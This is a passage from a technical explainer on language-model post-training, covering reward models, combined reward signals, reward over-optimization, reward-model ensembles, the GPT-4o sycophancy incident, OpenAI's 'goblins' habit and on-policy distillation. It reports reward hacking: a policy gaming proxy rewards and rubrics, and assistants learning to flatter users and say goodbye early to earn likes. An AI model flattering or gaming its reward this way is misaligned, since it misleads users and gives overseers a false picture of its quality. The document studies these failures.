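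They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward model would score the policy's own current answers. Each rollout's reward was this score, minus a penalty for excessive length if the score was positive, and they updated the policy with GRPO.

The choice of prompts turned out to matter a great deal:

- When they used the prompts of HH-RLHF, an older set of conversations from Anthropic, without filtering, the policy got noticeably worse at coding and following instructions.
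- HelpSteer3 has more complex requests, which the reward model could not score reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined.
- Prompts that involved tools or detailed instructions did not work either, because the reward model often could not tell whether an answer met all the conditions.

In the end, they used the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts left after filtering out examples with missing or defective answers. On Arena-Hard v2, where another language model compares answers, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. Scores on the other tests they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The finished model still trailed the official GLM-4.5-Air, a different post-trained version of the same base model, which won 60.3% in creative writing.

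So a separate scalar reward model can still be useful in 2026, at least when a developer uses it only for requests it can score. Amazon's recipe doesn't show that the reward model works better than a judge would have, because Amazon did not run this stage with a judge.

### Does it help to use one model for both roles?

Using the policy as judge leaves the developer with one fewer network to train and store. The judge can also improve along with the policy, whereas a frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Because the judge keeps changing, scores from different points in training may not be comparable, but this matters little under GRPO, which compares only answers from the same group.

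The main danger is that the policy and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious error. If the judge misses a fifth of all errors and its mistakes are unrelated to the policy's, it would overlook 4. If it instead shares the false belief behind 10 of the errors, it would overlook all 10 and a fifth of the rest, or 12 in total. If it also marks down correct answers because they contradict that belief, training makes the error more common.

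A model can, however, recognize some faults in its own answers. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, the model that recommended the wifi app also identified what was wrong with the advice when researchers asked it for a critique. Bai and colleagues found that revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first. Recognizing a fault is often easier than avoiding it, particularly when a principle or rubric points to it. Self-critique helps less when the fault comes from a false belief, because the model would apply the same belief when checking the answer.

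A judge can also work well when it comes from a different model family than the policy. Weng and colleagues used their Qwen judge to train four policies. GLM-4.7-Flash, from another company, gained 8.0 points on average, and the three policies built on Qwen models gained between 4.7 and 8.7. If the judge strongly favored text from its own family, the gains might differ more clearly between families. This is only weak evidence against such a bias, because the policies started from very different scores and the judge never scored its own answers.

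Separate reward models are not fully independent either. Language models helped label the data for the Skywork series, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models often worked better in training when they came from the same starting model as the policy, which is an argument for DeepSeek's approach. Judges and reward models can also fail in different ways. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language model judges chose flattering answers far more often than people or scalar reward models did, and a policy that judges itself could reinforce this tendency.

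How much the policy can exploit a judge probably depends on the task. Chang and colleagues used a judge with rubrics in an early instruction-following stage and saw no serious exploitation. They attribute this to the task being narrow and close to what the policy could already do. They considered training for open-ended quality much riskier, so they put that stage last. These observations come from one training run, without a controlled comparison.

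There is therefore less reason to use a separate network than it first appears, and more reason to use an outside source of information. A known answer, a test program or a human label can correct an error that the policy and the judge share, whichever network is the judge. To test this directly, researchers could train the same policy three times, with the policy itself, a frozen copy and an unrelated model as the judge, and have people compare the results.

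## What happens when several reward signals are combined?

Developers usually train a deployed assistant on several reward signals at once, such as helpfulness, safety and correct answers. The training software has to combine these signals before it updates the weights, so the result depends on the formula it uses as well as on the signals. Adding or changing one signal can also alter the effect of the others.

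### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 because helpfulness and safety can conflict. Instructions for making a bomb might help the person who asked, but they are not safe. Touvron and colleagues found that each reward model was better at its own task. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model matched the labelers' choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety model matched it 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

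Both scores run from 0 to 1. When Meta trained Llama 2 with PPO, each answer's reward came from only one of them:

$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *R_s* is the safety score and *R_h* is the helpfulness score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe answers, and for these only safety counted. For all other prompts, helpfulness counted unless the safety score was below 0.15. Some invented scores show the effect:

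| Prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Untagged | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Untagged | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Untagged | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The reward changes abruptly at the cutoff. When the safety score drops from 0.16 to 0.10, the reward drops from 0.90 to 0.10. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the cutoff were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer that scored above the cutoff would earn its full helpfulness score.

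Meta then applied the logit function, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), which turns 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.1 into −2.2. Finally, it whitened the results, which normally means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This made training more stable and put the reward on a suitable scale for the KL penalty.

### Weighted sums

A more common method is to multiply each reward by a weight and add the results:

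$$r=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_nr_n$$

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found in *GDPO* that the weights may not set the priorities a developer wants. If one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the policy often concentrates on it regardless of its weight. GRPO adds another problem. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and the policy writes two answers, the first of which earns neither. The second answer gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. *GDPO* therefore normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so the second answer gets twice the advantage if it earns both.

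They also describe enforcing priorities by giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. For example, a short answer might earn points for brevity only if it is correct. In their tests, this worked better than giving the harder reward a larger weight. Llama 2's rule is similar, since an answer had to reach a minimum safety score before its helpfulness counted.

### Over-optimization and the "gold" reward model

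Every learned signal in the mixture is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries got worse when they trained too hard against a single reward model. This is called over-optimization, and it happens when the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, working at OpenAI, measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion weights, as a "gold" model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

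They did this in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a fixed policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The numbers α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off.

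Take best-of-*n* with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | +0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | −1.25 |

The peak is at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

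### Why the true score rises and then falls

Part of the explanation is random error. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus noise, the answers with the highest scores are partly better and partly lucky. If true quality has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, each extra point of proxy score brings on average only 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, points of true quality. This kind of noise makes the gains smaller than the proxy predicts, but it never makes quality fall.

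Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length. The policy would then write answers far longer than any in the data, and the proxy would still give them high scores even though the extra length no longer helped. This explanation fits the curves, but the researchers did not isolate the cause experimentally.

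Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not over-optimize sooner.

The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

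Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model, as Anthropic did in its weekly rounds, should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time.

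Using a gold model also leaves out an important source of error. Real people sometimes prefer answers that are bad for them, but in the experiment an answer is good by definition if the gold model scores it highly.

### Does over-optimization still happen?

Overoptimization can still occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

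Over-optimization also occurs with newer judges that write out their verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges. A larger judge, fine-tuned on Reddit votes for stories, served as the gold standard and gave each policy an Elo rating, a number based on wins in paired comparisons. In one run, the judge and the policy each had 4 billion weights, and the judge reasoned in writing before choosing. The policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that step, a policy that learned from an untrained version of the judge had a rating of 542.

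More accurate judges often produced worse policies. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge saved partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The reasoning judges and the immediate-answer judges were trained with different methods, so the comparison does not show that reasoning caused the worse policies.

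Ratings also did not decline in every run, and several of the best runs peaked close to the end. On average, ratings fell 130 points from their peak with the reasoning judges and 60 with the others. The gold standard is also a weak guide to what people would like. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the immediate-answer run in only 42.

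Rubrics have the same weakness. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell, partly because the training judge gave credit for information the answer did not contain. Stronger judges only partly solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges rated a trained policy above its starting model when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model when they compared the answers without it. The policy had learned to meet the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out.

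Collecting more comparisons delays the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion weights. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises that square root by only about 40%. They tested best-of-*n* and a mathematical reweighting of stored answers, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

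### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model has a blind spot, others may not share it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying the random starting values of the last layer and the order of examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

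Suppose four of the models give answer A a score of 2, and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. All five give answer B a score of 2.5.

| Answer | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mean favors A because of one model's mistake, while the two cautious rules favor B.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion weights and, in some tests, reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-*n*, they saw no over-optimization under either cautious rule, even at 12,500 answers per prompt, but taking the mean did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

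The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one formula:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average is over the reward models' scores, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The result approaches the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

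The main drawback of ensembles is the extra computation. Fine-tuning five copies of a small model takes fairly little, but each copy must then score every rollout. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls this overhead prohibitive for large models. Ensembles also cannot correct an error that all their members share. If the labelers preferred flattery, five reward models trained on their choices would probably all score flattery highly.

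### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Developers can also use signals from ordinary users, who press buttons without following any guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled test of this at Meta. Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of an assistant, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changing only the weight for hearts.

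| Weight for hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart reactions come from a live test with at least a million prompts per version. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that weighted hearts most heavily learned to say goodbye too early. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

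### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user feedback in ChatGPT. An update to its GPT-4o model made the assistant sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

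*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains model updates. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained base model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. The rewards depend on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The company says the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

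The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

This could happen without anyone lowering the weight of the primary signal. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness and safety made up all of the reward weight at first, but only 77% after Meta added hearts with a weight of 0.3. OpenAI has not published the corresponding figures for GPT-4o.

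OpenAI is firm about what it changed and how the model behaved, but tentative about the cause, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and saying that each change "may have played a part". It also has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. A shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports the obvious test of training the same update without the thumbs ratings.

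OpenAI's checks before release had missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Testing whether users like a model is a poor way to catch problems caused by rewarding it for being liked, because both can favor flattering answers.

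### The goblins

OpenAI traced the next incident more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The pattern became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", had the model act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response, on average, as in other responses.

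OpenAI then compared rollouts for the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to rollouts with "goblin" or "gremlin". This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, though the percentage does not measure how much higher the scores were.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit spread. During training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread them further:

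1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers mention goblins.
3. The policy starts to mention goblins more often.
4. OpenAI uses some of the policy's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on these examples mentions goblins even more readily.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

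OpenAI is more cautious about how the habit spread than about where it began. It writes that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, and that later training "can" reinforce such a habit. The creature words in the fine-tuning data are consistent with the loop, but OpenAI does not report training a model without those examples to measure their effect.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

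### Do separate signals have separate effects?

All the reward signals change the same weights, so a habit that one signal rewards on some prompts can appear on others. The Nerdy reward still acted most strongly where OpenAI intended, which is how the company could trace it. In Meta's experiment, a larger weight for hearts reduced helpfulness even though each reward model had its own set of prompts. Han and colleagues think some trade-off is unavoidable when a fixed amount of training has to serve several goals.

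Testing changes one at a time is therefore not enough. OpenAI had tested parts of the GPT-4o update separately, and each had looked beneficial. A reward signal's effects can also persist after the signal is removed if developers reuse answers from the model it trained as training data. To get rid of the goblins, OpenAI had to remove the reward and clean its training data.

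## How do recent models order their stages?

Most published recipes follow one of three patterns. Some developers train one model through a single sequence of stages. Others first train several copies of the model to be specialists, each strong in one domain, and then fine-tune one model on the specialists' answers. A growing number also train specialists but combine them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a specialist's token probabilities.

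| Model | Developer and date | Stages after pretraining and mid-training | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT on the model's own best answers, final RL | Single sequence |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, late 2025 | SFT, DPO, RL with verifiable rewards | Single sequence |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, February 2026 | SFT, reasoning RL, agentic RL, general RL | Single sequence |
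| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, December 2025 | Six specialists trained with RL, SFT on their answers, one mixed RL run | Specialists, then fine-tuning |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft, June 2026 | Three specialists trained with RL, SFT on their answers, final RL | Specialists, then fine-tuning |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi, January 2026 | SFT, about six specialists, on-policy distillation | Specialists, then distillation |
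| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, April 2026 | More than ten specialists, each trained with SFT and RL, then on-policy distillation | Specialists, then distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, June 2026 | SFT, then two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists | Specialists, then distillation |

RL stands for reinforcement learning, and in agentic tasks the model uses tools over many steps. The stage orders for DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra come from the survey by Lambert and Timbers. The other three recipes come from Xiaomi's, Microsoft's and DeepSeek's own reports. The survey also supplied the number of DeepSeek-V4's specialists and the order of Microsoft's last two stages.

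DeepSeek went through all three patterns in 15 months, with R1, V3.2 and V4.

### One model, one sequence

DeepSeek-R1 went through four stages:

1. SFT on examples of written reasoning, which DeepSeek calls a cold start.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.
3. SFT on the model's own best answers, which DeepSeek selected by rejection sampling.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning.

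DeepSeek first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, then used it to get reasoning started in the full R1 run. Lambert and Timbers see large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main driver of R1, and SFT as a way to pass on and refine the behavior it produces. In InstructGPT, by contrast, SFT came only at the beginning.

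Olmo 3 uses a simpler order, which updates the Tülu 3 recipe for reasoning models. The Allen Institute trained both a reasoning version and an ordinary assistant version with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Z.ai trained GLM-5 with reinforcement learning in three stages, first on reasoning, then on agentic tasks, and finally on general use. The order makes sense because an agent has to reason about what to do at each step.

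When a model is trained in a sequence of stages, each stage changes the same weights, so a later stage can damage abilities the model learned in an earlier one. Z.ai added distillation between stages to GLM-5's recipe. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-5 as an example of a model that needs to combine or recover abilities from different domains and stages. The single-sequence and distillation patterns therefore overlap.

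Some developers train several skills together instead of in separate stages. Moonshot AI fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, on text and then ran reinforcement learning on text and images together. The reinforcement learning covered coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks.

### Fine-tuning one model on the specialists' answers

To build MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft first trained specialist models for science, coding and safety from the same mid-trained model. It then used the specialists' reasoning and answers as SFT examples to produce a single model with skills from all three domains, and improved that model with a final run of reinforcement learning.

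Distillation here means only that one model learns from another's outputs. In this recipe both models are Microsoft's own, and Microsoft AI states that it used no distillation from other companies' models. DeepSeek followed much the same plan for DeepSeek-V3.2, using six specialist models and ending with a single GRPO run on a mixture of tasks.

This method is simple because the specialists only have to produce text. The developer can check the answers, discard the bad ones and store the rest. However, the new model trains on text it did not write. After deployment it has to continue from its own sentences, including any mistakes, and the specialists' answers may contain few examples of recovering from them. The final reinforcement learning stage helps because the model trains on its own answers.

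Microsoft's results suggest that the method is still competitive. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while MiMo-V2-Flash scored 94.1% after on-policy distillation. The comparison is weak evidence about the recipes, since Microsoft's model has about three times as many weights and came out five months later.

### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation combines an advantage of reinforcement learning with an advantage of SFT. As in reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own answers. As in SFT, it gets a signal for every token. One training step goes like this:

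1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The software sends the prompt and the answer to the teacher for that domain.
3. The teacher processes the whole text once and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
4. The software makes tokens more probable if the teacher considers them more likely than the student does, and less probable if the teacher considers them less likely.

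The loss is the average log-ratio between the student's and the teacher's probabilities:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}\right]$$

Here *π_θ* is the student, *x* is a prompt from the set *D*, and *y* is the student's answer. The loss is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Researchers call this direction the reverse KL because it averages over the student's text, while ordinary distillation averages over the teacher's.

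The same log-ratio with its sign reversed serves as the advantage of each token:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible at some point in an answer:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage if the student picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
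| B | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.56 |

The teacher gives token A twice the probability that the student does, so if the student picks A, the advantage is log 2, or +0.69. The teacher gives B only a tenth of the student's probability, so if the student picks B, the advantage is log 0.1, or −2.30. Training therefore discourages B much more strongly than it encourages A.

The student picks B half the time, so its average advantage at this point is 0.3 × 0.69 − 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.2 × 0.56, or about −0.83. This average is the negative of the KL divergence, and it reaches zero only when the student and the teacher give every token the same probability.

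An answer of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 separate advantages in this method, whereas GRPO gives all its tokens the same one. The teacher's signal can also be combined with a reward. By default, Xiaomi adds the advantage from an outcome reward, such as one computed with GRPO, multiplied by a constant α:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}+\alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

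The outcome reward lets the student improve on its teacher. Without it, a token that leads to a correct answer can still get a negative advantage because the teacher would have written something else.

Recipes differ in how much of the teacher's prediction they use. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a loss that uses only the token the student picked, which is one row of the table above. *DeepSeek-V4* describes distillation over the full vocabulary, which uses every row. This gives a less noisy signal but requires more memory and computation.

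### Xiaomi's teachers and results

MiMo-V2-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 15 billion of its 309 billion weights for each token. Xiaomi began post-training with SFT on millions of examples, whose answers came from the company's own specialized models. The company then trained teacher models for search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety.

The coding teacher, for example, was trained on problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. It could read and edit files and run commands, and the project's tests determined its reward. Xiaomi used about 120,000 coding tasks and ran more than 10,000 test environments at once.

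The report compares the student before distillation, the best available teacher for each test, and the student afterwards:

| Test | Subject | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL) | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 | Mathematics | 76.9 | 82.6 (RL) | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL) | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL) | 73.4 |
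| Tau2-Bench | Customer service with tools | 75.9 | 79.6 (RL) | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | Customer service with tools | 92.7 | 95.0 (RL) | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 84.7 | 84.7 (itself) | 84.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 84.9 | 84.9 (itself) | 84.3 |
| HLE, no tools | Very hard expert questions | 21.2 | 21.2 (itself) | 22.1 |
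| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Difficult requests | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | Creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

"Itself" means that the best teacher was the student as it was before distillation. A frozen copy of that model gives the student nothing new to learn, but it pulls the student back toward its original answers when training in other domains changes them. The loss is then the same as the KL penalty in RLHF, with the frozen copy as the reference model.

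On the seven tests with a separate teacher, the student matched or slightly beat the teacher on five and came within a point on SWE-Bench Verified. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the gains over the starting student are mostly between 3 and 8 points. These results are good evidence that one model can learn most of what several teachers learned.

The report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains is too strong. On BrowseComp, the student closed only 2.9 points of the 9.2-point gap with its teacher, and in creative writing it lost 3.9 points.

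Xiaomi also compared training with only the outcome reward, only the teachers' signal, and both, using AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. It presents the training curves as evidence that distillation works better than traditional post-training, but the report's text gives no scores for the three runs. A program can check the answers on both tests, so the comparison doesn't show how well distillation works for conversation or writing.

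### Which teachers pass on their skills?

The BrowseComp teacher was the only one in Xiaomi's table trained with SFT alone. This may explain the poor result, because Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Train4Merge* that students learn more from teachers trained with reinforcement learning. They started every teacher and student from the same 9-billion-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, and paired teachers with similar scores.

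The difference was clearest in operating phone apps, where the starting model completed 17.7% of the tasks. The SFT teacher completed 22.8%, but its student completed only 19.9%, a gain 44% as large as the teacher's. The teacher trained with reinforcement learning completed 23.4%, and its student completed 24.2%. In the other two domains, geometry problems and finding items on a screen, both kinds of student beat their teachers, and the students of the reinforcement learning teachers again did better than those of the SFT teachers.

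The advantage was smaller when three teachers taught one student. The student averaged 60.0% with the reinforcement learning teachers and 59.0% with the SFT teachers.

Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning keeps a teacher's weights closer to the shared starting point, which makes the teacher's predictions easier for the student to learn. Their measurements fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing only the distance. Either way, a developer choosing among teachers should look at more than their scores.

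### Failures in long answers

Fu and colleagues studied distillation that uses only the token the student picked and found three ways it goes wrong. In their experiments, the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the teacher was OpenThinker3-7B, a version of the same model fine-tuned on reasoning.

- Most of the picked tokens got a negative advantage, so the few with positive advantages had a large influence. Some of these were filler words that did little for the answer.
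- The teacher became a poor guide when the student's text no longer resembled anything the teacher would write. If the student had started repeating a sentence, the teacher also predicted further repetition and gave those tokens acceptable scores.
- The two models sometimes split the same text into different tokens. The student might write the marker that opens its reasoning in three pieces where the teacher expects others, and it would lose reward for a harmless difference.

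The remedy for the first two problems is to compare the models' probabilities for several tokens that the teacher considers likely, and to keep the student from picking very improbable tokens. The software can ignore the tokens affected by the mismatched markers.

| Model | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 28.2 |
| Distillation on picked tokens | 36.4 |
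| The same, ignoring problematic markers | 40.7 |
| Distillation on several likely tokens | 41.7 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Fixing the markers alone therefore gives more than half of the improvement over the basic method. Developers who train the teachers and the student from one model with the same format, as Xiaomi did, should have less trouble with this. Even the best version closed only about half the gap to the teacher. This fits the findings of Huang and colleagues, since the teacher had learned its reasoning through SFT.

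The usual method also deliberately approximates the gradient. A token affects everything the student writes after it, so the exact gradient would credit each token with the log-ratios of all later tokens. In practice, the software uses only the token's own log-ratio. Fu and colleagues show that this biases the gradient but makes training much less noisy. The worst-case variance grows with the fourth power of the answer's length for the exact version, and with the square for the approximation.

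### Imbalance between teachers

A student with several teachers may learn much more from one than from another. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, measured this with a model of 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of tasks, trained separate teachers for mathematics, coding and instruction following, and then tried several ways of combining them:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following | Average | Share of the specialists' gain |
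|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 0% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 35.6% |
| RL on all three domains at once | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 29.0 | 49.3% |
| Merging the teachers' weights | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 | 71.7% |
| Improved distillation | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 83.4% |
| Three separate specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 32.4 | 100% |

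Ordinary distillation did worse than training one model on all three domains with reinforcement learning, and worse than the better of two methods that combine the teachers' weights directly.

The main cause was the length of the answers. Instruction-following requests made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens used in the updates, because their answers were on average about a twenty-fifth as long as the others. The loss weighted all tokens equally, so mathematics and coding dominated the updates.

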